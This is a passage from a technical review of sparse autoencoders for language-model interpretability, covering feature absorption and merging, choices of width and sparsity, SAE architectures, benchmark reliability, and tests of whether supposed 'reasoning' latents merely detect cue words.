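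Dorrell checked a public SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with the classic L1 loss. On the web text used for training, 3,700 latents fired often enough to test. None of their 14 million pairs violated the condition, and neither did sampled groups of up to 100 latents. No pairs violated it on English Wikipedia either, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Applying the SAE to other layers also produced violations, with more at layers further from layer 8.

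Most of the violations were nested pairs. On French Wikipedia, a latent for French loan words fired on much of the text, including every place where a latent for "as" and "like" fired. In code, a latent for stray spaces in prose fired on indentation. It also fired everywhere that another latent did, which had fired on islands and beaches in ordinary text.

None of the latents are nested on the training text, which is striking because English is full of nested concepts. GPT-2 may still represent hierarchies, since the L1 loss would hide them in any case. Passing the test is also weak evidence that the latents match the model's features, because absorbed latents pass, and so does any pair with one sufficiently strong exception. The condition is more useful as an easy-to-compute warning that a dictionary does not suit new data.

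### When one shared latent replaces several

An SAE can also drop the children and keep only what they have in common. *HiPACE* calculates when this gives a lower loss for a family of concepts such as apple, banana and pear. Each child has the direction *v* + α*r*, where *v* is shared by the family and *r* is specific to that child. The vector *v* and all the *r* vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. When α is small, the children are nearly identical.

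If *k* children are present at once, the activation is *k* times *v* plus *k* specific parts, each of length α. The loss is the squared error plus a fixed penalty λ for every active latent, however strong it is.

| Strategy | Active latents | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each child | *k* | 0 | *k*λ |
| One shared latent along *v* | 1 | *k*α² | λ + *k*α² |

The costs are equal when

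$$\lambda = \frac{k\,\alpha^2}{k-1}$$

and the shared latent is cheaper when λ is above this value. With α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.50 for two children, 0.375 for three and 0.28 for ten. If only one child is present, the shared latent is never cheaper. Concepts are therefore most likely to lose their own latents if they resemble one another and often appear together.

*HiPACE* calls this outcome "absorption", but the term usually means nearly the opposite. Here, the general direction replaces the specific latents. It predicts that Matryoshka SAEs adopt the shared direction at a lower λ, which therefore doesn't contradict reports that these SAEs reduce absorption in the usual sense.

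The formula compares only these two strategies. *HiPACE* also considers mixtures of a shared latent and some child-specific ones, and finds that no mixture beats both. But it leaves out dictionaries with a separate latent for each combination of children, which would represent any combination without error using one active latent, for a penalty of λ. A family of eight children would need 255 such latents. The boundary therefore applies to dictionaries too narrow to hold these latents, and does not identify the best dictionary overall.

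On artificial data, the predicted boundary was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings. This mostly confirms the arithmetic, because the check compared the losses of the two strategies directly. Trained TopK SAEs are a harder test, and they switched strategies close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

The evidence from a language model is weaker. For Pythia-160M, the researchers preregistered a prediction that a correlation would be −0.6 or lower, but it was +0.41. They traced the problem to differences in family size and devised another measure that compares how well the decoder columns match parent and child directions. They finalized this measure before applying it to new families of nouns, where it gave correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. However, the parent and child directions had the same median effect on the model's output when added to its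 activations. The intervention therefore supports a claim about the family as a whole, but not the claim that the SAE has a distinct parent latent.

### Nested features in TopK dictionaries

The L1 and *HiPACE* penalties both favor dictionaries that use less. Peng and colleagues instead study dictionaries with a fixed limit on the number of active latents, as in a TopK SAE, and reach a more optimistic conclusion.

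Their strongest uniqueness result assumes that activations are exact sums of at most *K* features and that every combination of *K* features occurs at varied strengths. Under these assumptions, no dictionary other than the true features can reconstruct the activations perfectly with fewer than *K* active latents per input, or with the same width and *K*. A narrower dictionary needs at least 2*K* active latents on some inputs. Nested features break the second assumption because a child feature never occurs without its parent.

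Another theorem covers nested features in families with one parent and two children. If the dictionary is wide enough and can use as many latents at once as there are features present, it has a latent that fires on nearly the right inputs for each parent and each child in the most common families. The theorem does not guarantee that these latents have the right directions, because the identity above does not determine the child's direction. It also requires the strengths of parent and child to vary enough, because otherwise a single latent with a fixed mixture could represent both.

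If this theory is right, a parent that disappears as an SAE gets wider should return when the SAE is wider still. Peng and colleagues tested this on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as a single vector. For example, in the narrowest SAE, the latent for the prefix "a" fired on 96% of the items beginning with "ab". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the "a" latent fired on 24% of them, and a separate latent for "ab" had taken on part of the "a" direction. In the widest SAEs, detection of "a" improved again. The dip also disappeared when they gave the narrower SAEs as many active latents as the widest ones, which suggests that too few active latents had caused it.

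The widest SAE for one model, with 131,072 latents, also contained chains such as music, jazz and John Coltrane. Peng and colleagues counted 114,762 parent–child pairs in it, but they identified the pairs from correlations between latents, so the nesting need not be strict. The contrast with GPT-2 still makes sense, because a TopK SAE does not penalize large latent activations, and if it has enough active latents to cover every feature present, it gains nothing by freeing one.

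Peng and colleagues also report that about 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents have a match in every wider SAE, which is evidence against the idea that wider SAEs only split features more finely. But their threshold for a match was a cosine similarity of 0.7. A fully absorbing latent along *p* + *c* has a similarity of 0.707 with both *p* and *c*, so a match does not rule out absorption. The results also come from embedding models, and activations inside a language model may behave differently.

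### Trained SAEs and the best dictionary

Levine asks mathematicians to determine, as an open problem, when every dictionary with the lowest loss recovers the true feature directions and when it merges some of them, given how similar the directions are, how many features are active and how their appearances are correlated. Plascencia reports that Levine's research agenda answers this for one nested pair, where the best dictionary has one latent along the parent and another along the joint direction of parent and child. Both authors call this a merge, but the earlier calculation of absorption gave the same arrangement.

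The agenda also specifies the larger experiment described in the previous section, which Plascencia carried out in part. Its 256 features had random directions in 64 dimensions and formed 128 pairs. The planned grid varied the share of nested pairs, the L1 penalty and the SAE's width, giving 165 settings with 20 runs each. The full procedure required computing the exact gradient over all 262,144 training examples at every step, and Plascencia followed it in ten settings (200 runs). Another 3,300 runs covered the whole grid with ordinary small batches.

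No run recovered all the features or produced a merge, as mentioned earlier. Across the 200 full runs, only 215 of the 51,200 possible matches between a feature and a latent reached a cosine similarity of 0.95, or 0.42%. Reconstruction was nearly perfect all the same, with an error of about 0.1% of the signal at most. The following settings show what made a difference:

| Share of pairs nested | λ | Latents | Median best cosine similarity | Features matched |
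|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.47 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.001 | 256 | 0.57 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 3.6% |

The penalty and the width mattered more than nesting. In the larger set of runs, the best setting without nesting matched 4.6% of features, and the best setting with every pair nested matched 4.5%.

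This does not establish that nesting is harmless, because the experiment changed both the nesting and how often features appeared. An ordinary feature appeared on 1 in 32 inputs, but a nested child appeared on only 1 in 1,024. Each child therefore had about 256 training examples instead of 8,192, and the average number of features per input fell from 8 to about 4. The extra nesting may have made recovery harder while the smaller number of features made it easier. A fair comparison, which Plascencia lists as future work, would need independent features as rare as the nested children.

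Chanin and colleagues' artificial experiments gave much clearer results, but their features were few and perpendicular. In Plascencia's data, about eight features overlapped on each input. A rough calculation suggests how much harder this is for an encoder. If each latent projects the input onto its feature's direction, a present feature gives a reading of about 1 to 2, and interference adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.54. Around eight absent features would then exceed a threshold of 1 on a typical input, as many as are present. An encoder with one linear step and a ReLU can't correct these errors afterwards. The proof for two features avoids the problem by assuming the best possible strengths.

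The criteria were also strict. A latent counted as a merge only if it was almost entirely a mixture of two features and had a cosine similarity of at most 0.9 to each. For perpendicular features, this excludes partial absorption with δ below about 0.48. Plascencia also used the classic L1 loss without the extra training that revives dead latents. Newer SAEs might recover more features, and Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, treat sparse coding as a way to disentangle features in superposition. Still, the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations almost perfectly without having found their features.

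### What the encoder can separate

The encoder also limits which concepts a latent can detect, whatever the loss. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as the set of activations to which it applies. They prove that a single latent can isolate a concept only if the convex hull of the concept's activations does not intersect the convex hull of all other activations. A group of latents that must all be active at once can isolate it only if the concept's convex hull contains no other activations.

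"Extreme temperature" is a simple concept that fails both tests. If activations run along a line from cold to hot, mild temperatures lie between the two extremes, so any region that several flat boundaries enclose must include the middle if it includes both ends. Similarly, if the activations for other dogs lie among those for Labradors, enclosing a region this way cannot isolate Labradors, even with the extra boundaries a wider SAE provides.

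In the worked example's nested pair, one flat boundary separates *p* and *p* + *c* from inputs without the parent, so an encoder could detect every case of the parent, and only the loss prevents it. If a linear probe succeeds where a latent fails, that is evidence that the loss caused the failure, because the probe's boundary is also flat. Zhang and colleagues prove only that suitable latents exist, not that training finds them. Their proofs also do not apply directly to TopK SAEs, where a latent's activity depends on the other latents.

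### Agreement between training runs

In a real model, nobody can compare latents with the true features, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a definition of identifiability that researchers can test. Under this definition, SAEs trained separately on the same kind of data should learn nearly the same directions and strengths, up to order and sign.

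They prove that this happens when several conditions hold. Reconstruction must be nearly perfect, and decoder columns that are active on the same input, or on either of two inputs, must be close to perpendicular. The strengths must vary, and the latents must appear in varied combinations. For example, each latent needs a pair of inputs that share that latent and no other. A nested child's latent cannot meet this requirement if its parent's latent fires on every input where the child's does.

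But the requirement applies to the learned latents, not to the true features. After absorption, the parent's latent does not fire when the child's does, so both latents can meet the requirement. Two SAEs could absorb "short" in the same way and count as perfectly identifiable. If separate runs disagree, at least one has not found the true features, but they can also agree when neither has.

Nelson and colleagues modified a TopK SAE in stages to improve agreement. They measured the average cosine similarity between matched directions in two runs, and the overlap between the sets of latents active on the same input (1 is identical):

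| SAE | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active latents | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Also a penalty on overlapping columns | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Also an encoder with five steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The artificial features were independent and could have negative strengths, which put the standard SAE at a disadvantage because it would need two latents per feature. The last row still suggests that a one-step encoder can be the bottleneck when many features overlap. With five steps, the SAE became almost perfectly consistent.

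On Pythia-160M, the same encoder gave the most accurate reconstruction of the four SAEs and the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining obstacle is optimisation. Greater agreement also did not make the latents better at detecting known concepts. On SAEBench's k-sparse probing test, all four SAEs had an accuracy of about 0.91, with the standard one very slightly ahead.

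## Choosing width, sparsity and architecture

Anyone who trains an SAE, or picks one from a public collection, has to choose a width, an L0 and an architecture. No known combination avoids every distortion, but each choice affects which distortions are worst, so the best combination depends on the concept.

### Width

Wider SAEs merge less and absorb more. *Feature hedging* reports an especially high hedging degree at 4,096 latents and below.

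A narrow SAE is therefore more likely to have a latent without gaps for a broad concept such as "animal", though that latent probably contains parts of other concepts too. It may have no latent for a rare concept. The usual advice is to train SAEs of several widths and compare them, but each width needs its own training run.

### L0

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) argues that L0 has a correct value, although researchers often treat it as a free choice. It also argues that a common way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the SAE with the lower error at a given L0, can favour the wrong one.

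One paper used synthetic data with 50 correlated features on perpendicular directions, with an average of 11 present at a time. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 18, some latents became mixtures, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent contained a bit of the features that correlate positively with its main one, and a negative amount of those that correlate negatively. Yet this SAE had a squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE with the true directions and the same L0. The paper also proves that when L0 is too low, the true directions are not a local minimum, so training moves away from them even if it starts there.

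It also matters whether L0 falls or rises during training. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 still found the features, while one that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many of its mixtures.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder columns. Latents that contain the same companion feature resemble one another, which raises this average. For example, two otherwise perpendicular latents that each have a similarity of 0.25 with a third feature have a similarity of 0.06 with each other. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0.

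They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models the average jumped when L0 fell below about 200, and k-sparse probes did best at around the same L0 on more than 100 classification tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The first-letter latents described earlier fit this pattern, since their F1 score was higher at an L0 of 160 than at 40 or 640.

An L0 of 200 may not be right for other models or widths. The curve for one Gemma layer was also nearly flat over a wide range, so the proxy is more useful for ruling out an L0 that is too low than for finding the best one. There may be no single best value, since some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200 while others seemed more mixed.

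*Feature hedging* appears to conflict with this, since it reports that L0 had only a minor effect on the hedging degree compared with width. But that metric works by adding latents, which doesn't fix a shortage of *active* latents, so it could easily miss this kind of merging.

### TopK, JumpReLU or L1

BatchTopK makes L0 easy to set, but JumpReLU is less sensitive to a poor choice of settings, probably because each latent has its own threshold. In the artificial data, JumpReLU reached an L0 close to the true one across a wide range of penalty weights. On Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing when L0 was high.

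*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that the older L1 penalty can make the latents with the largest ablation effects more reproducible than TopK does. In many language models, a few enormous activation values put most of the variance along one direction. TopK does not penalise how strongly latents activate, so several latents can share the reconstruction of this direction in countless ways, and each training run arrives at a different one. These latents also tend to have the largest ablation effects. With TopK on GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents with the largest effects had no match in a second run, although latents in general recurred much more often. With ReLU and an L1 penalty, all 50 had a match.

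This matters to anyone who picks a latent for deception because ablating it has a large effect. To fix the problem, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With this change, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents recurred in the affected models. The two Gemma 2 models they tested hardly had the problem even without the fix.

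TopK also performs poorly when features have very similar directions. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) tested it on artificial data of this kind, without the usual extra loss for reviving dead latents, and over 95% of its latents died. About 41% died in their own design, which combines an adaptive L1 penalty with a penalty on squared activation strengths.

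### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE contains several widths at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and required the first 2,048 to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors:

$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert h - \hat{h}_m \rVert_2^2$$

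where $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents.

The earlier example of a parent *p* and child *c* shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the parent's latent is in the inner level and the child's is not. On *p* + *c*, the inner error is 1 if the parent's latent is active and 2 if absorption makes it inactive. With an L1 penalty at both levels, absorption reduces the penalty by 0.59λ in the full SAE and by another λ in the inner level, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above 0.63. Without the inner level, absorption lowers the loss for any positive λ.

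Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the female-words latent no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent that fired on all female names, including "Lily".

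On Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It used an average of one latent per first letter instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. As the width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, its scores on most tests held steady or improved, while those of other designs often fell.

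However, the inner levels are narrow SAEs, so they merge features. An inner level of 2,048 latents is well within the range where the hedging degree was high.

Merging and absorption push the parent latent's encoder row in opposite directions, so *Feature hedging* proposes weighting each level's loss so that the two effects cancel. In artificial data with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave nearly perfect latents. A weight of zero led to absorption, and a very large weight led to merging.

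On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers trained SAEs with five levels and made each level's weight a fixed fraction of the next one's. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, did better than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE on k-sparse probing and feature splitting, and the absorption rate remained low. But one set of weights can't suit every family of features, because the balance depends on how often each child feature appears. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested levels also don't ensure that the same features reappear in another training run.

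### Penalising similar latents

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, add a penalty to an existing SAE instead of changing its structure. For each latent, the method finds the latent with the most similar decoder column and computes

$$\rho^2\left(\lVert z_1 \rVert_2 + \lVert z_2 \rVert_2\right)$$

Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two columns, with negative values set to zero, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ list the strengths of the two latents on every input in a batch. The penalty is the average of this quantity over all latents.

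Because of the sum in brackets, splitting a concept between latents increases the penalty. Suppose a concept appears at strength 1 on 100 inputs. An L1 penalty is the same whether one latent covers them all or two latents cover 50 each. But the length of $z$ is 10 for a single latent, and for two latents the lengths add up to 14.1.

The sum is less effective against absorption. In a batch of 100 inputs where the parent is active on 25 and the child on 5, the sum is smallest at δ = 1/3, where δ is again the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. By itself, the sum would therefore reduce strong absorption but encourage a mild form. The factor ρ² helps because it is zero only when the columns are perpendicular. Jin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee depends on a condition, which they report held for 88.1% of the absorbing pairs they checked.

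Jin and colleagues tested C2R on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents. It reduced absorption and splitting compared with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, without making reconstruction worse. It is less clear whether C2R beats a Matryoshka SAE. Matryoshka SAEs had lower absorption in the main comparison, but Jin and colleagues report that C2R had the lowest in five repeated runs at an L0 of 100, where the absorption rate was 0.19 for BatchTopK and 0.036 for Matryoshka. C2R's main advantage is better reconstruction, but Matryoshka SAEs are only slightly worse than BatchTopK in this respect. On a scale where 1 means that the model's output is unchanged, BatchTopK scored 0.962 and Matryoshka 0.960.

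Comparing every pair among 65,536 latents would be slow, so the method compares latents within random groups of 8,192, at every fifth training step. Any given pair is therefore compared about once in 40 steps, and training takes around 10% longer. The more serious drawback is that models often store related concepts in similar directions, so the penalty will also push apart some features that should be close together.

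### Matching pursuit

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces the encoder with matching pursuit, an older procedure that picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. Later choices depend on earlier ones, which seems well suited to a hierarchy. On *p* + *c*, for example, matching pursuit can select the parent first and then find the child in the remainder.

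The procedure does not remove the incentive for absorption, because a latent along *p* + *c* still does in one step what would otherwise take two. The procedure's measured improvement is in reconstruction, and its drawback is easiest to see in data where the true features are known.

### SynthSAEBench

Most experiments with known features use only a few. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It generates each activation in four steps.

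1. Every feature *i* gets a random number $g_i = \sum_k F_{ik}\,\epsilon_k + s_i\,\eta_i$. The 25 values $\epsilon_k$ are shared by all features, which creates the correlations, and $\eta_i$ is noise specific to the feature. The feature is present if $g_i$ exceeds a threshold, which is higher for rarer features.
2. A hierarchy removes some of these features. It consists of 128 trees in which each parent has four children, down to three levels below the root, and covers 10,880 features. A child disappears if its parent is absent, and if several siblings are present, one chosen at random remains.
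3. Each remaining feature gets a strength. A child is stronger when its parent is.
4. The activation is the sum of the features' directions, multiplied by their strengths, plus a constant.

An activation contains 34 features on average. The correlations from the first step are mild. With the standard settings, the random numbers of two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. Most of the difficulty comes from the hierarchy and from overlap between directions.

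Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents, so that there were more features than latents, as with language models. They used L0 values between 15 and 45, with five training seeds for each setting. They measured how closely the decoder columns matched the true directions and how well each latent detected the feature it matched best.

| Method | Reconstruction | Match with true features | Other results |
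|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Poor | Best, with an F1 of up to 0.88 | Many dead latents at low L0 |
| BatchTopK | Intermediate | Intermediate | Some dead latents at low L0 |
| JumpReLU | Intermediate | Close to BatchTopK | Few dead latents |
| Standard L1 | Poor in a version with deeper trees | Poor in that version | Best directions when strengths vary a lot |
| Matching pursuit | Best | Poor | No dead latents |
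| Linear probes with labels | Not applicable | Mean F1 of 0.974 | AUROC of 0.9999 |

When the directions overlapped more, matching pursuit's reconstruction improved but its match with the true features got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it was using chance overlaps between features to fit the activations. Increasing the correlation between features had a similar but milder effect on most SAEs, which reconstructed the activations better but detected features slightly less well.

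The probes found a linear direction for almost every feature in the same activations, so the SAEs' failures come from how SAEs learn and not from features being represented non-linearly. The benchmark is an easy case because its features are linear by design and their directions overlap less than in Plascencia's experiment, where no SAE recovered the features. An architecture that does badly on the benchmark is unlikely to do well on a language model, but a good score doesn't guarantee good results there.

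### SAEs compared with ordinary probes

The same gap appears in language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE-based detectors with simple linear probes. According to the summary in *Feature hedging*, the linear probes did better on inputs both similar to and different from their training data, even with very few training examples.

This is strong evidence against using SAEs as detectors, because a ready-made dictionary should help most when labels are scarce or the data change. SAEs could still be useful for discovering concepts that nobody has labelled. A probe's higher score may also partly reflect a confounder in its labels.

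### How far to trust the benchmarks

Many claims about SAE architectures rest on SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of its tests by repeating them on the same SAE, following SAEs through training, and, where possible, comparing scores with the ground truth in synthetic data.

Results were poor on the two tests that bear most directly on co-occurring concepts. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), experimenters train a classifier on biased examples, such as a set where every doctor is male. They then ablate the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they ablate the latents most associated with one class and check whether the probe for that class degrades more than the probes for other classes.

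When 500 latents were ablated, scores on both tests fell as training progressed, as if an untrained SAE were better. In the artificial data, SCR scores also correlated negatively with true quality when many latents were ablated. TPP with 50 latents averaged 0.094 on one public SAE, but two SAEs' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably.

The most reliable test was sae-probes, a version of k-sparse probing with 113 datasets, where a difference of 0.004 to 0.008 is enough to distinguish two designs. Small changes in design are still hard to evaluate. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of levels, three times each. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the four designs with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different design ranked first for each of the three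 training seeds.

Matryoshka SAEs did very well on SCR and TPP in Bussmann and colleagues' comparison, but those scores are now weak evidence for choosing them. Their much lower absorption rate and their results on SynthSAEBench are better reasons.

When one direction dominates the activations, an SAE can score well on reconstruction while missing much of the remaining variance. If that direction accounts for a share *w* of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the SAE's fractional error on the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − *w*) times the reported error. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

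### Training data

Much less is known about the choice of training text. Jin and colleagues doubled the amount of web text from 500 million to 1 billion tokens, and separately switched to the Pile, a more varied collection that includes academic writing and dialogue. C2R remained at or near the top on measures such as absorption and splitting. But these collections are all broad, so the results don't show how an SAE would differ if its training text came from one domain or had been rebalanced so that two concepts appeared together less often.

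In theory, rebalancing the training text should help separate a particular pair of concepts. In the earlier calculation, 5% of the specific feature's appearances came without the general one, and the general feature's latent fell to 0.67 when both were present. If that share were 50%, the latent would fall only to 0.98. Adding examples of lies told outside role-play to the training text should therefore reduce absorption between deception and role-play. Making the two independent should also remove the reason for a narrow SAE to merge them.

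Rebalancing the text would not help with strictly nested concepts, because every Labrador is a dog. The rebalanced text would also still contain thousands of other correlations. An SAE trained on unusual text may work poorly on ordinary text, as Dorrell's test on GPT-2 suggests.

### A short decision guide

Whatever the purpose, it is worth trying several values of L0, starting high, and rejecting those where the average decoder similarity jumps. Comparisons between similar SAEs need several training seeds. The other choices depend on the aim:

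| Aim | Reasonable choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a concept that has labelled examples | An ordinary linear probe | It inherits any confounder in the labels |
| Find a broad concept with many special cases | A Matryoshka SAE with lower weights on the inner levels | About 50% more training time, slightly worse reconstruction and some merging |
| Find a rare or narrow concept | A wide SAE | More absorption, so broader latents will have gaps |
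| Replace activations with reconstructions while changing the model's output as little as possible | BatchTopK or JumpReLU, perhaps with C2R | More absorption without C2R, and a risk of pushing related features apart with it |
| Separate two concepts that usually occur together | Training text that includes each one without the other | Little direct evidence so far, and no help with strict nesting |

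## Testing whether a latent tracks a concept or its usual companion

Even a well-chosen SAE has thousands of latents, and someone still has to pick one and name it. Reasoning is a good test case because researchers have reported latents for it and because there are obvious phrases that usually accompany it. "Wait", "let me" and "first, I need to" are far more common in a model's step-by-step reasoning than in other text, so researchers can easily mistake a latent that detects those phrases for one that detects reasoning.

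### How researchers pick a latent

The usual method compares two sets of text, one with the concept and one without, and picks the latents whose activations differ most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used this method and then tested what it had found. For each text they took a latent's highest activation on any token. They then computed Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation:

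$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The 100 latents with the highest *d* became the candidates.

A latent that detects a single word can score very high on this measure. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1 on "wait" and on nothing else, and "wait" occurs in 40% of the reasoning texts and 2% of the others. The averages differ by 0.38 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.36, so *d* is 1.05. In Ma and colleagues' main experiments, the average *d* of the top 100 latents was between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

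Ranking latents by AUROC, or by how much more often they fire on reasoning, gave similar results. This is expected, because any score computed from the same two sets of texts can be high for latents that respond to any difference between them. The reasoning texts were worked solutions to maths problems and step-by-step answers to general questions, while the other texts came from a broad collection that includes web pages, so a latent for algebra could also rank highly. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents were the same for both reasoning datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they track reasoning in general.

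### Why a sparsity penalty favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect cues among the candidates. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait". The vector *g* stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, such as the phrasing and the choice of steps. It is random, spreads evenly over *n* other dimensions, and has an average squared length of 1. The dictionary already contains a separate, perpendicular direction for the cue and for each of the *n* dimensions, so the only question is which strengths minimise the squared error plus the L1 penalty.

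Because the directions are perpendicular, each strength can be worked out separately. The best choice is to move the true value towards zero by λ/2, or to use zero if the value is smaller than that. The cue therefore keeps a strength of *a* − λ/2, however large *n* is. The spread-out part has to divide its energy (squared length) of *b*² among *n* dimensions, so its typical value in each is about *b*/√*n*. When *n* is large, nearly all of these values fall below λ/2 and disappear. The theorem states that the expected energy that survives is at most

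$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

With a penalty-to-signal ratio λ/*b* of 0.4, *u* is 0.2√*n*. The proof also contains an exact formula, which gives even lower values than the bound:

| Dimensions (*n*) | *u* | Most spread-out energy that can survive | Exact share | Share of the cue's energy that survives if *a* = *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
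| 25 | 1 | 48% | 15% | 64% |
| 100 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% | 64% |
| 400 | 4 | 0.007% | 0.0006% | 64% |

A similar result holds for TopK, but the decline is slower. With 10 active latents, the bound is 38% for 400 dimensions and 5% for 4,000. Unlike absorption, this effect doesn't need one concept to be nested in another.

The model leaves out the encoder and training, and it allows negative strengths, which most SAEs do not. A trained SAE could learn latents for common patterns of reasoning, such as checking a calculation, but the model contains no such patterns because *g* is equally likely to point in any direction. The most important simplification is that *g* averages to zero. The cue is then the only thing that all the reasoning texts share, and reasoning has no direction of its own. If reasoning had one, the L1 penalty would preserve that direction as readily as it preserves the cue. The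 theorem therefore describes what happens if reasoning is spread over many dimensions, and Ma and colleagues use it only to motivate their experiments.

### Token injection

These experiments covered 22 combinations of six language models, several layers, the two reasoning datasets and the ranking measures. For each candidate latent, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it fired most strongly in reasoning texts. They inserted three of these tokens into 64-token passages of ordinary text and measured the change in activation, again as Cohen's *d*. They also tried inserting pairs and triples of consecutive tokens, and tokens with the words that usually precede them. They categorized each latent by its largest effect across eight such methods.

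| Category | Effect of the inserted tokens (*d*) | Share of latents, 14 main configurations | Share of latents, Gemma 2 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 23–66% | 1–8% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% | 4–18% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% | 29–36% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55% | 44–57% |

The first three categories together contain 45% to 90% of the latents in the main configurations, but some of these latents show very small effects. If activations follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that a passage with the inserted tokens has a higher activation than one without them only 56% of the time. The token-driven latents are much stronger evidence, but the Gemma 2 models had hardly any. Some of the usual candidates respond mainly to words, but the number depends heavily on the model and its SAE.

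The test also suits only some concepts. If a supposed reasoning latent fires when someone inserts "wait", that counts against it, because the word alone isn't reasoning. But a latent for dogs should fire when someone inserts "dog", so the same result wouldn't count against it.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues then examined up to 20 of the context-dependent latents in each configuration with the help of Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

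1. Gemini saw the latent's top tokens and some reasoning texts that activated it strongly, and proposed a pattern that the latent might detect.
2. It wrote texts that fit this pattern but contained no reasoning. Such a text counted as a false positive if the latent's activation exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
3. It also paraphrased reasoning texts that had activated the latent. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.
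4. It repeated this for up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and stopped once it had three successes of each kind.

One latent in Gemma-3-4B fired on sentences that state a purpose and then list what someone must do first and next, including directions for tourists visiting a ruined temple. Another fired on words such as "separately" and "individually", including in a text about ironing shirts. None of the 248 latents in the main configurations or the 126 examined in the other configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Three quarters of the searches took at most two rounds.

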